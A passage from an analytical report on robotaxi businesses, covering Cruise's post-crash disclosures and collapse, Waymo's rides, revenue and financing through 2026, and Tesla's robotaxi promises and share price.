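Cruise's press staff had been telling reporters that the car came to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, at first without knowing that this was false. But senior managers decided at the 6:45 meeting to leave the company's public statement unchanged, and the press staff repeated the false claim into the afternoon. According to one participant, the managers feared that editing the statement would damage their credibility.

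That afternoon, engineers asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that one crash did not justify this, given the fleet's overall record. Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That distance is less than 2% of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, too short to show much about the risk of deaths. At Larkfield's fares, grounding 400 cars would have cost about $100,000 a day in revenue. The larger commercial risk was probably to the expansion Cruise wanted the DMV to approve.

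### What the authorities saw and heard

Cruise's staff planned to show officials the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Wood played it from his home computer over a poor connection.

| Authority | What happened on October 3 | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Wood played the video twice with connection problems, and nobody discussed the dragging | It made no further request |
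| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | The video cut out or stopped before the dragging, and Cruise did not mention it | The same afternoon |
| DMV | Most Cruise staff recalled showing the full video, with interruptions; the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | October 13 |
| CPUC | Cruise described the crash by telephone without the dragging; it says it offered the video, which the CPUC's analyst denies | October 19 |
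| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it | They watched it at the meeting |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement after the crash the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone raised it, but nobody did. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although the agency's rules required an account of what happened after a crash. A paralegal was mainly responsible for those reports. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

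Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that managers had misunderstood their duty to be open with the government and the public. The best evidence that employees did not intend to mislead regulators is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to the city, so it could hardly have expected to keep the dragging secret from the DMV.

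Some evidence weighs against Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent. Two interviewees said an employee at the DMV meeting had expressed relief that officials did not ask about the movement. Staff also had the rest of the day to call the DMV and correct the omission, but none did. They may not have planned to deceive anyone, but they knew an important fact and seem to have hoped officials would not ask about it. The firm's clients were the two companies under investigation, which is another reason to treat its conclusion with some caution.

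### The penalties and the larger costs

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said that the car's behaviour suggested the fleet could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's silence had made it harder for the DMV to judge the danger. Cruise then paused driverless operations in every city and later paused supervised driving too.

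| Date | Consequence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Recall to change how cars respond after a collision | 950 driving systems |
| November 2023 | Vogt resigned | |
| December 2023 | Layoffs | 24% of staff |
| Last quarter of 2023 | GM's restructuring charges for Cruise | $0.5 billion |
| June 2024 | Settlement with the CPUC | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Settlement with NHTSA | $1.5 million |
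| November 2024 | Agreement with the Justice Department | $500,000 |

Eleven employees who were directly or indirectly involved in the briefings also left. Cruise had first offered to pay the CPUC $75,000 when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024).

GM's annual report for 2023 said only that regulators "perceived" that Cruise's staff had not been explicit about the car's second movement. Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A headline on 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024) described the payment as a fine "for lying".

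The three settlements totalled about $2.1 million. Cruise used nearly $2 billion in cash in 2023, so the penalties equalled little more than nine hours of its spending. Fines of that size give a company almost no financial reason to disclose a crash fully. The threat to its permits was far more serious, because its spending would continue during a suspension.

### GM stops paying

In January 2024, Barra told investors that GM remained committed to Cruise and that Cruise's technology was sound, but that GM would invest more slowly, Smart Cities Dive reported. GM expected to cut Cruise's expenses by about $1 billion that year.

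General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025) shows that it largely succeeded. Excluding depreciation and property write-downs, Cruise's costs fell from $3.4 billion to $2.3 billion. Its free cash flow still worsened, from about −$1.98 billion to −$2.24 billion, because companies do not always pay costs in the year they record them.

On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. Mathews (2024) wrote that the decision came as a surprise because GM executives had said for more than a year that the cars would soon return. By then, GM and other investors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise (Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*).

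General Motors cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to build a large business and an increasingly competitive market in *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024). S&P Global reported that GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told investors the company had been weighing the capital required against future profits. GM planned to buy out Cruise's remaining shareholders and merge Cruise's engineers with its own to work on Super Cruise, its Level 2 driver assistance system, and eventually on driverless cars for private owners.

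GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year after completing the restructuring in the first half of 2025. That was about half of what Cruise had used in 2024. The announcement led to another $0.5 billion in charges.

### Would Cruise have closed without the crash?

GM showed no sign of abandoning Cruise before the crash in October 2023. Cruise's adjusted loss grew by 43% that year, mostly because it spent more on development, and it was still preparing to open in new cities. After the crash, Cruise lost its permits, its chief executive and a quarter of its staff. The competition that GM cited in 2024 as a reason for leaving was partly a result of the crash, because Waymo kept expanding while Cruise's driverless cars stood idle. Alphabet funded Waymo throughout those years, which suggests that large losses alone do not force a parent company to give up.

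But Cruise's finances were already weak. If each car had earned a margin of $20,000 a year, Cruise would have needed about 135,000 cars to cover its 2023 loss. Starting from 400 and doubling the fleet every year, it would have reached that number in 2032, after well over $10 billion in further losses and the cost of the cars. Even without the crash, it had almost no chance of earning $1 billion in 2025.

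Cruise was also running out of its own money. It sold $1.9 billion of investments in 2023 and ended the year with $1.3 billion in cash, enough for about eight months at the rate it used cash that year. GM would have had to decide again on funding in 2024 anyway. It chose to lend more, and Cruise's long-term debt to GM's car business rose from about $0.5 billion to $2.4 billion by the end of 2024.

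GM knew about the dragging, the suspension and the federal investigations, and still lent Cruise enough to operate for another year. This is the best evidence that the crash alone did not end Cruise. The crash did make that year much less useful, because Cruise could not show that a larger driverless fleet would lower its cost per ride. Without that evidence, it also had little to offer outside investors who might have shared the funding with GM.

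GM probably left because of the economics, and the crash probably explains why it left in 2024. Without the crash, GM would most likely have looked for partners within a year or two, as Ford had done for Argo. Cruise might have found them, since it would have had paying passengers in several cities. Cruise might even have kept its permits after the crash if its staff had described the dragging on the first morning. The DMV let the cars continue for three weeks after a collision it knew was serious, though it could still have suspended them over its concern about how they drove near pedestrians.

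## 2024 to 2026: Waymo's rides, revenue and losses

After GM closed Cruise, Waymo was the only company selling driverless rides on a large scale in the United States. It provided about five times as many paid rides a week in the spring of 2026 as in the summer of 2024. Alphabet reports Waymo's financial results only as part of its Other Bets segment, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

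### Rides, vehicles and cities

| | Paid rides per week | Vehicles | Cities | Rides per vehicle per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 700 | 3 | 20 |
| May 2025 | 250,000 | 1,500 | 4 | 24 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 19 |
| October 2026 | 500,000 | 4,000 | 15 | 18 |
| Aim for the end of 2026 | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | | 18 |

All of these figures are approximate, and Waymo usually announces them as minimums. Hong reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. The 2025 total works out to an average of 288,000 rides a week.

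Growth in Waymo's rides slowed in the middle of 2026. Waymo had reached 500,000 rides a week by the time Alphabet published its first-quarter results, according to Value The Markets' *Alphabet (NASDAQ: GOOGL) Posts 63% Cloud Growth* (2026). In November, Waymo still reported more than 500,000.

The number of cities grew much faster. Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Las Vegas later that month. In October it enlarged its service area in five cities by nearly 250 square miles within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

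Waymo aimed to provide one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. At 18 rides per vehicle per day, that would take 8,000 vehicles, which is also the fleet size it reportedly wanted by then. Waymo will almost certainly miss the target. It had only 4,000 vehicles in mid-October and would have to add more than 380 a week for the rest of the year, compared with about 30 a week since February.

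### Busy cars in California, quieter ones elsewhere

California's regulator, the CPUC, publishes much more detailed data than Waymo does. Hubbard (2026) analysed the third-quarter figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave a record of about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, which was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than the previous peak in April. Ride numbers were weak in July and August, partly because Waymo had paused freeway driving, and the quarter's total of 4.08 million was 3% below the second quarter's.

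*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's count of Waymo's fleet by city in September, which lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, out of at least 3,800 nationwide. Combining that count with the CPUC's data gives a rough comparison between California and the other states.

| September 2026 | California | Other states |
|---|---|---|
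| Rides per week | 357,000 | 143,000 |
| Vehicles | 2,100 | 1,700 |
| Rides per vehicle per day | 24 | 12 |
| Yearly fares per vehicle at $20 a ride | $175,000 | $88,000 |

Waymo's cars in California appear to be about twice as busy as those in other states. The gap may be smaller, since the second column is based on a national total of exactly 500,000 rides. With 550,000, the cars outside California would average 16 rides a day. Waymo is also new to many of the cities outside California, and a service needs time to attract regular customers. Expansion into these cities explains why the national average fell from 24 rides to 18 while the company was growing.

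If direct costs are $70,000 a year per car, as at Larkfield, a car has a contribution margin of about $105,000 in California and $18,000 elsewhere. At $16 a ride, the margin outside California disappears.

### An estimate of Waymo's revenue

Waymo's fares in San Francisco averaged $19.69 in January 2026. At that average, 500,000 rides a week would bring in $9.8 million a week, $128 million a quarter or $512 million a year.

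The fare is the weakest part of this estimate. The average comes from prices offered in an app in San Francisco, an expensive city, before any discounts. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber takes part of the fare. A national average of $15 would reduce the estimate to $98 million a quarter, while 550,000 rides a week at $20 would raise it to $143 million. Waymo therefore probably brought in between a quarter and two-fifths of Other Bets' revenue in the third quarter.

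### Why the segment's revenue hardly grew

Waymo's rides grew by half or more in a year, but the revenue of Alphabet's Other Bets grew by 8%. That revenue did not grow over the first nine months of 2026. The table combines Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q1 2026* (2026) and *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026) with third-quarter results from Hong and 2025 revenue from 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026).

| Other Bets, $ million | Revenue 2025 | Revenue 2026 | Operating loss 2025 | Operating loss 2026 |
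|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 450 | 411 | 1,226 | 2,100 |
| Second quarter | 373 | 382 | 1,246 | 1,799 |
| Third quarter | 344 | 372 | 1,430 | 2,050 |
| **Nine months** | **1,167** | **1,165** | **3,902** | **5,949** |

The most likely explanation is that the health company Verily left the segment. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists Verily, Waymo and the internet provider GFiber as the main sources of Other Bets revenue. In March 2026, Verily announced in *Our Next Chapter* (2026) that it had become independent and that Alphabet no longer had a controlling stake. A company stops counting a business's sales as its own once it gives up control, and Alphabet's 2026 filings accordingly list only transport and internet services as the segment's main sources of revenue.

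The CPUC's data supports this explanation. Waymo gave about 1.4 million more rides in California in the third quarter than a year earlier, which would be worth about $28 million at the San Francisco fare. The whole segment's revenue also rose by $28 million. Since Waymo was growing in other states too, some other revenue in the segment must have fallen.

Verily's departure is a weaker explanation for the first quarter, when revenue fell by $39 million, because Verily announced its independence only on March 19. Unless Alphabet gave up control well before then, sales at Verily or another of the businesses were already falling.

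GFiber will leave the segment next. Alphabet agreed in March to transfer GFiber to a new company, in which Alphabet will keep just under half the shares, and expected to complete the deal in late 2026. After that, the segment's revenue will probably fall sharply but will come mostly from Waymo.

The pending sale also slightly reduces the segment's reported losses, because Alphabet has stopped recording depreciation on GFiber's $7.1 billion of property and equipment. If those assets last another 20 years, the change lowers the segment's costs by nearly $90 million a quarter.

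The segment's losses include the costs of the drone delivery company Wing, the research laboratory X and several other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is smaller.

### Empty miles and cheaper cars

Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Total miles rose by 18% while rides fell. Hubbard suggested that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars were driving around areas Waymo planned to open, or that the return to freeways had left the cars badly distributed.

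The earlier worked example put the illustrative cost of a robotaxi at $1.38 per mile driven. That comes to $2.35 per paid mile with 41.1% empty miles, and $2.66 with 47.9%. The 31-cent increase is about what Waymo would save per paid mile if each car cost $50,000 less. Spread over five years at about 31,000 paid miles a year, that saving is 32 cents per paid mile.

Waymo is trying to make that kind of saving with the Ojai, a newer vehicle it is adding to a fleet made up mostly of modified Jaguar I-Pace cars. The Ojai is a van built by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, and its sixth-generation Waymo system has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four laser scanners instead of five. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) described the Ojai as more cost-effective and put the number in service at about 300 in August. That was less than a tenth of the fleet, too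 few to have much effect on the third-quarter accounts.

The IEA's rough figure of $70,000 is still the best available estimate of a Waymo vehicle's cost. Waymo also agreed in 2024 to use Hyundai's Ioniq 5, an electric car. A second supplier should help Waymo bargain over prices and make it less dependent on a Chinese vehicle while the United States charges high tariffs on Chinese vehicles.

In August 2026 Waymo announced that it had built its own chip for its robotaxis, according to Dina (2026) in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. A custom chip raises fixed costs to reduce the cost of each car. If it cost $200 million to develop and saved $5,000 per car, for example, Waymo would need 40,000 cars to recover the money. That would be expensive for its present fleet but makes sense for the larger one it hopes to have. Waymo may also want the chip for faster or more efficient computing,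 which this calculation leaves out.

### Remote assistants and depots

Waymo reported having about 70 remote assistants on duty in early 2026, when it gave 400,000 rides a week. At an illustrative $40 an hour, they would cost about $470,000 a week, or $1.18 a ride. The real figure is probably lower because about half of them worked in the Philippines. Eliminating remote assistance would therefore save at most about 6% of a $20 fare.

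Hubbard counted 161,824 times in the third quarter when a car in California stopped and remote staff helped it, or about four for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the second quarter, so the cars did not need help less often over the summer. At that rate, driving without passengers also adds to the work of remote staff.

Cleaning, charging and repairing 4,000 cars at the depots probably costs more, although Waymo does not publish the amount. Waymo hires other firms to do this work in some cities. It chose Moove, a vehicle-fleet company, for Phoenix in 2024 and the car rental company Avis for Dallas in 2025. An outside operator may already have buildings and staff, which lets Waymo open sooner and with less capital. But the operator also needs to make a profit, so the arrangement can cost more per car once a fleet is large.

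Alphabet said the losses of Other Bets grew in the first half of 2026 mainly because of employees' pay and fees for outside services. Those fees may include payments to depot operators, but Alphabet didn't identify the services in its filing.

### Fares and the partnership with Uber

Waymo has been able to charge more than its rivals. In the spring of 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that an average ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 with Waymo and $15.58 with Uber, a difference of 31%. By January 2026, Waymo's average price had fallen to $19.69 and Uber's had risen to $17.47, narrowing the difference to 13%. At those prices, a passenger who tips an Uber driver $2 pays almost as much as for a Waymo ride.

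These prices show that many people will pay extra for a ride without a driver, at least in San Francisco, but not that millions would. The cost models of the late 2010s predicted an enormous market at fares far below those of taxis, but Waymo has so far charged at least as much as taxis. The rise in empty miles may mean that it now has enough cars in California to serve everyone willing to pay those prices. If so, it will have to cut fares to fill a much larger fleet. A 10% cut would reduce what each car in California earns by about $17,500 a year.

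Waymo finds its own customers in most cities, but in Austin and Atlanta passengers order its cars through Uber's app. Uber also arranges the cleaning, charging and repairs there. In September 2026, these two cities had more than 500 of Waymo's cars, about one in eight.

Uber already has millions of customers, so a new fleet can be busy from its first week. Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, said in 2025 that Waymo's cars in Austin completed more trips a day than 99% of the city's Uber drivers. The comparison favors robotaxis because they can work almost around the clock, while many Uber drivers work only a few hours. Uber's drivers also cover the evening rush, so Waymo doesn't have to pay for extra cars for those hours.

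In return, Waymo gives up part of the fare and much of its contact with passengers. It reportedly plans to leave the partnership. If Uber kept a quarter of each fare, to take an illustrative share, a car that gave 20 rides a day at $16 would earn Waymo $240, the same as 15 rides in Waymo's own app. Waymo would also have to take over the depots or find another operator. Leaving may still make sense in a city where Waymo is already well known. Uber's customers are worth more to it in a new city, where its cars seem to average about 12 rides a day.

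### Sixteen billion dollars from shareholders

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion in a share sale that valued the company at $126 billion. That is about 250 times its estimated yearly revenue, but well below Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate of $175 billion.

Waymo's parent, Alphabet, disclosed that it had provided the "significant majority" of the $16 billion. According to its accounts, Alphabet received about $3.8 billion in the first half of the year from selling stakes in businesses it controls. Even if all of that came from Waymo's new investors, Alphabet must have contributed about $12 billion.

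The $126 billion valuation is less informative than it would be if outsiders had supplied all the money, because Alphabet already owns most of the company and has little reason to resist a high price. But outside investors apparently put in several billion dollars at the same price, so the valuation also reflects their judgment.

Alphabet can afford to keep funding Waymo, as it had $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. But it is spending far more than before on data centres for artificial intelligence. In the second quarter its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $5.8 billion, and in June it sold $49.6 billion of new shares. Ford stopped funding Argo when driverless cars had to compete with electric vehicles for money. Waymo now has to compete with data centres in a similar way, though Alphabet is much richer than Ford.

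Alphabet's shareholders have also become less patient. The company lost $482 billion in market value the day after it published its third-quarter results, almost four times Waymo's valuation. Hong reported that analysts attributed the drop to the search business rather than Waymo.

### Five billion dollars from lenders

In October 2026 Waymo took on its first debt, a $5 billion loan, after initially seeking a little over $3 billion. The investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the loan, and ten other lenders joined. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by Dina, Waymo pays 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate.

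If the benchmark is *b*, the yearly interest is

$5 billion × (*b* + 5.25%)

The 5.25 points alone cost $262.5 million a year in interest. The total is about $413 million with the benchmark at 3% and about $463 million at 4%. Waymo would owe interest equal to 80% to 90% of the estimated $512 million it collects in fares. The segment's operating loss excludes this interest.

Alphabet could have borrowed the money far more cheaply, since it pays only 0.52 percentage points above the benchmark on some notes due in 2028. The 4.73-point difference comes to about $237 million a year in interest on $5 billion. The comparison is rough because the two debts have different terms, but a gap that large suggests the lenders do not have a full guarantee from Alphabet.

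Waymo has little of the steady cash flow or property that usually secures a loan. At $70,000 each, its 4,000 cars would have cost about $280 million, a small fraction of the loan. The lenders must be relying mainly on Waymo's ability to raise more money, from Alphabet or from others, and they charge a high rate because it might be unable to. The loan gave Waymo cash without it having to sell more shares, and Alphabet did not have to supply the money.

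Waymo also has to pay interest on the loan when its cars are not running, whereas shareholders receive nothing during a pause and have no right to demand payment. If Waymo stopped its whole service for four weeks, it would lose about $39 million in fares and still owe $32 million to $36 million in interest.

The interest is a new but still small pressure on Waymo. Other Bets' costs were about $186 million a week in the third quarter, and the interest would add about 5% to Waymo's costs even if Waymo accounted for all of that. Repaying the $5 billion will be harder. As the repayment date approaches, Waymo will need positive free cash flow, a new loan or more money from Alphabet, and a long suspension then would be much more dangerous than one today.

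Together, the $16 billion and the $5 billion would cover the segment's entire operating loss for about two and a half years at the third-quarter rate. The money should last Waymo longer if the segment's other businesses cause much of the loss, but Waymo's spending is still rising.

### The plan for 20,000 vehicles

Waymo intends to use part of the loan to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) for the news site Semafor. KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* adds an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Unnamed people familiar with the matter described the plan, which Waymo has not promised publicly. Waymo's 2018 plan for Jaguars was also for 20,000 vehicles.

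Waymo has much better grounds for the new plan than it had for the old one. In 2018 it had not yet sold a driverless ride, but it now has customers in 15 cities and knows how its cars perform. It can also pay for the vehicles, since another 16,000 at $70,000 each would cost $1.1 billion, less than a quarter of the loan.

Building and using the cars will be harder. To grow from 8,000 to 20,000 cars in one year, Waymo would have to add about 230 a week, nearly eight times its rate for most of 2026. It would also need more chargers, depots and permits. At 18 rides a day each, 20,000 cars would provide about 2.5 million rides a week, five times the current number.

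At $20 a ride, that fleet would bring in about $2.6 billion a year, or roughly half of one percent of Alphabet's sales, which are running at about $510 billion a year. Even if the plan succeeds, Waymo will still matter to Alphabet's shareholders mainly for its potential.

### Growing losses as investment or as warning

The hopeful view is that Waymo is losing money now to build a much larger service. Its engineers develop a single driving system for all its cities, and it hires staff and prepares depots before a city produces any fares. The California figures support this view, because revenue of $175,000 a year per car can cover the car's upkeep and leave a large contribution to research. The losses have also grown more slowly than the number of rides. Other Bets lost about $315 per Waymo ride in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $380 a year earlier, assuming rides in that earlier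 quarter matched the 2025 average.

Some of the increase in losses may not have used any cash. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet recorded $1.1 billion of pay in awards it does not expect to settle in its own shares, up from $0.4 billion a year earlier. Shares in subsidiaries such as Waymo probably account for much of that. If so, they explain up to half of the $1.4 billion increase in the segment's loss for those six months. Such awards still reduce existing shareholders' ownership of the company.

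At the third-quarter rate, Other Bets would lose $8.2 billion a year. The next table shows how many more cars Waymo would need to cover its share of that loss if other costs stopped growing, with its share taken as either half or all of the loss.

| Yearly contribution margin per added car | Waymo causes half of the loss | Waymo causes all of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $105,000, as estimated for California | 39,000 cars | 78,000 cars |
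| $50,000 | 82,000 cars | 164,000 cars |
| $18,000, as estimated for other states | 228,000 cars | 456,000 cars |

The planned 16,000 extra cars are not enough in any of these cases. Waymo would need more than twice the fleet it wants for 2027, with every new car as busy as those in California were in a record month. That seems unlikely, because a company normally opens its best markets first. San Francisco has high fares, expensive parking and many people keen to try new technology. The next cities may never be as profitable, and more cars in California would compete with one another for passengers.

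The sceptical case is stronger for the next two or three years, since Waymo would still depend on outside money in 2028 even on the most favourable figures in the table. The business may still succeed, because Waymo, unlike Cruise, appears to earn more from a busy car than the car costs to run. Growth can therefore reduce its losses if research spending levels off. Whether it can reach a large enough fleet depends mostly on the cars outside California. Waymo can eventually pay for its own research if those cars move from 12 rides a day towards 24 as their cities mature; otherwise, each new city will add rides but very little money.

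## 2019 to 2026: Tesla's robotaxi promises and its share price

Tesla, the electric car maker that Elon Musk runs, operates far fewer robotaxis than Waymo, although it has promised far more. In early September 2026 it had 420 self-driving vehicles registered in Texas, where its service began, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Waymo had about 4,000 nationwide a month later. Because Tesla sells cars, it does not need a parent company to pay for its robotaxis, but its share price depends heavily on a robotaxi business that is still very small.

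### Musk's dates and what happened

| Date | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No driverless rides until about the end of 2025 |
| April 2019 | Up to $30,000 a year in profit for an owner whose car joins Tesla's network | Owners' cars still need an attentive driver |
| January 2025 | Paid rides without supervision in Austin in June 2025 | Rides began that month, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat |
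| July 2025 | Service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Two by then, and seven by July 2026 |
| October 2025 | Production of the Cybercab in the second quarter of 2026 | Met |

The Cybercab is a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Musk first promised in October 2024 to build it before 2027, and a year later he gave a more precise date, as Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) confirms that production began on time. Tesla may have met this date, unlike the others, because it can start production even if its software isn't ready.

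Musk made the 2019 promises at an event for investors. Tesla was about to report a quarterly loss of $702 million, and less than two weeks after the event it began selling more than $2 billion of shares and convertible bonds. The timing gave Musk a reason to make bold promises, though it does not show that he doubted the date he gave.

When Tesla promised owners a profit, it assumed that a robotaxi would cost less than 18 cents a mile to run. The illustrative cost formula includes 20 cents a mile for energy and wear alone. To earn $30,000 a year from 36,000 paid miles, an owner would need a margin of 83 cents a mile, about three times the 27 cents that Nunes and Hernandez assumed for a taxi company.

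Tesla now expects to give owners driverless software in mid-2027. Dow (2026) pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that for the past decade Tesla had usually said the software would arrive at the end of the following year.

### One system for every road

Musk called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", according to *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg. Tesla relies on cameras and wants the same software to drive on any road. Waymo also uses laser scanners and radar, maps each city in detail, and opens one service area at a time. In October 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla had millions of cars on the road that would become self-driving "with a software update", according to AlphaStreet's transcript.

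If this works, Tesla avoids most of the costs that slow Waymo down. Customers have already paid for the cars, and they supervise the software while it improves. By October 2025 they had driven more than six billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which despite its name is a Level 2 driver assistance system. A situation that arises once in a million miles would have come up about 6,000 times in that distance, compared with about once a year for Uber's test cars in 2017.

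Tesla's cheaper hardware saves much less than a safety monitor costs. Musk promised a price below $30,000 for the Cybercab, about $40,000 less than the IEA's figure for a recent Waymo vehicle. Over five years and 180,000 paid miles, that difference saves 22 cents a mile. A safety monitor adds $4 a mile in the same example, or $144,000 per car per year. If relying on cameras means keeping the monitor for one more year, the added cost is more than three times what the cheaper car saves over its five years.

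Waymo removed the human safety monitors from its cars in Phoenix in 2020, more than five years before Tesla did the same in Austin. This is the best evidence that expensive sensors were worth their price in those years, although Waymo also started its research much earlier. Tesla's approach could still prove cheaper in the long run if the company can now expand its service quickly.

Tesla's statements in July 2026 weakened the idea that a software update would be enough for every car. Musk said that cars with older computers would need new hardware. He also said that Tesla could not put many Cybercabs on the road until it had fitted some with steering wheels and pedals and collected data from them, because the software had to adjust to a new chassis. Lars Moravy, a vice president of engineering, told investors that Tesla had to satisfy rules that differed from city to city.

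### The service since June 2025

Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025. By October its cars had driven 250,000 miles there and more than a million in the Bay Area, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The accompanying summary calls the Austin miles "unsupervised", but a Tesla employee still rode in each car. The Bay Area service is a taxi with driver assistance, because an employee sits in the driver's seat and supervises FSD.

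Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor in Austin around the end of 2025. By July 2026, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them (15%) without a monitor. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March.

Tesla's total driverless miles then grew from 380,000 to nearly two million in ten weeks, or about 18% a week. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the total at one million in early September. It was nearly two million by the end of that month, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report on Tesla's third-quarter results. At that growth rate, Tesla drove roughly 300,000 driverless miles in the last week of September, which only 260 cars could cover if each drove 60,000 miles a year.

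The Cybercab carried its first paying passengers in Austin on September 3, 2026. Tesla's app sends either a Cybercab or a Model Y, depending on availability and the number of passengers. Passengers can press a button to make the car pull over and connect them to Tesla's support staff. Tesla had 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas that week. *Tesla Cybercab launches as autonomous Robotaxi* (Wilson, 2026) reported that they ran only within a fixed part of Austin.

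### Car sales pay for the research

| Tesla, $ billion | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28.10 | 28.24 | 28.05 |
| Research and development | 1.63 | 2.37 | 2.76 |
| Operating profit | 1.62 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Capital spending | 2.25 | 5.79 | 4.73 |
| Free cash flow | 3.99 | −1.09 | 1.53 |
| FSD customers (million) | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.74 |

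Tesla still makes a profit, unlike Waymo or Aurora, but its operating profit fell by 56% in a year. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) linked the fall to higher spending on artificial intelligence and the company's humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla does not publish how much of its research budget goes to robotaxis. It held $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay for years of delay.

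Customers' payments for FSD cover only a small part of Tesla's research spending. Tesla calls all of its FSD customers subscribers, but in July its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that 55% of them had bought the software outright. The other 45%, about 670,000 people, would bring in roughly $200 million a quarter if each paid $99 a month. That is about 8% of Tesla's research and development spending in the second quarter. Subscriptions should become more important because Tesla has stopped selling the software outright in most markets, and more than three-quarters of its new cars in North America now come with a subscription.

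Tesla's revenue table for the second quarter has no line for robotaxi fares, which are probably too small to list separately. At the $3.20 a mile Tesla charged in San Francisco in January, 2.5 million paid miles would have brought in $8 million over 13 months, about as much as its other businesses bring in every 40 minutes.

### The fall of July 2026

Before Tesla published its second-quarter results, the stock market valued it at about $1.48 trillion, or 166 times the profit that analysts expected for the coming year. That implies an expected profit of about $9 billion. At 20 times that profit, Tesla would be worth about $180 billion, an eighth of its market value. Investors were paying for businesses that Tesla had yet to build, chiefly robotaxis and robots.

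On the July 22 call, executives answered questions about a rollout that was slower than investors had expected. A year earlier, Musk had spoken of growth at a "hyper-exponential rate". The day after the call, Tesla's shares fell 9.8%, and the company lost more than $140 billion in market value. That loss exceeded the $126 billion at which investors had valued all of Waymo in February.

A one-year delay could explain a fall of that size. At a 10% discount rate, it would cut the present value of distant profits by 9%, or about $135 billion if those profits make up nearly all of Tesla's value.

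Nobody can separate the effect of the robotaxi timetable on the share price from that of the other bad news. Earnings per share had missed forecasts by 20 cents, the operating margin was down to 1.4%, and Tesla planned more than $25 billion of capital spending for the year. Investors also clearly did not punish Tesla for each of its many missed dates. The company was worth about $45 billion when Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and its value grew more than thirtyfold while the promise went unfulfilled, although its car sales also grew several times over in those years.

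A lower share price takes no cash out of Tesla, so its position is easier than Aurora's. But it reduces the value of the shares that employees and Musk own. Musk's pay award, which shareholders approved in November 2025, depends on Tesla reaching a series of market values from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion and meeting operating targets. One of those targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, the number he first promised for 2020.

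### When the monitor leaves the car

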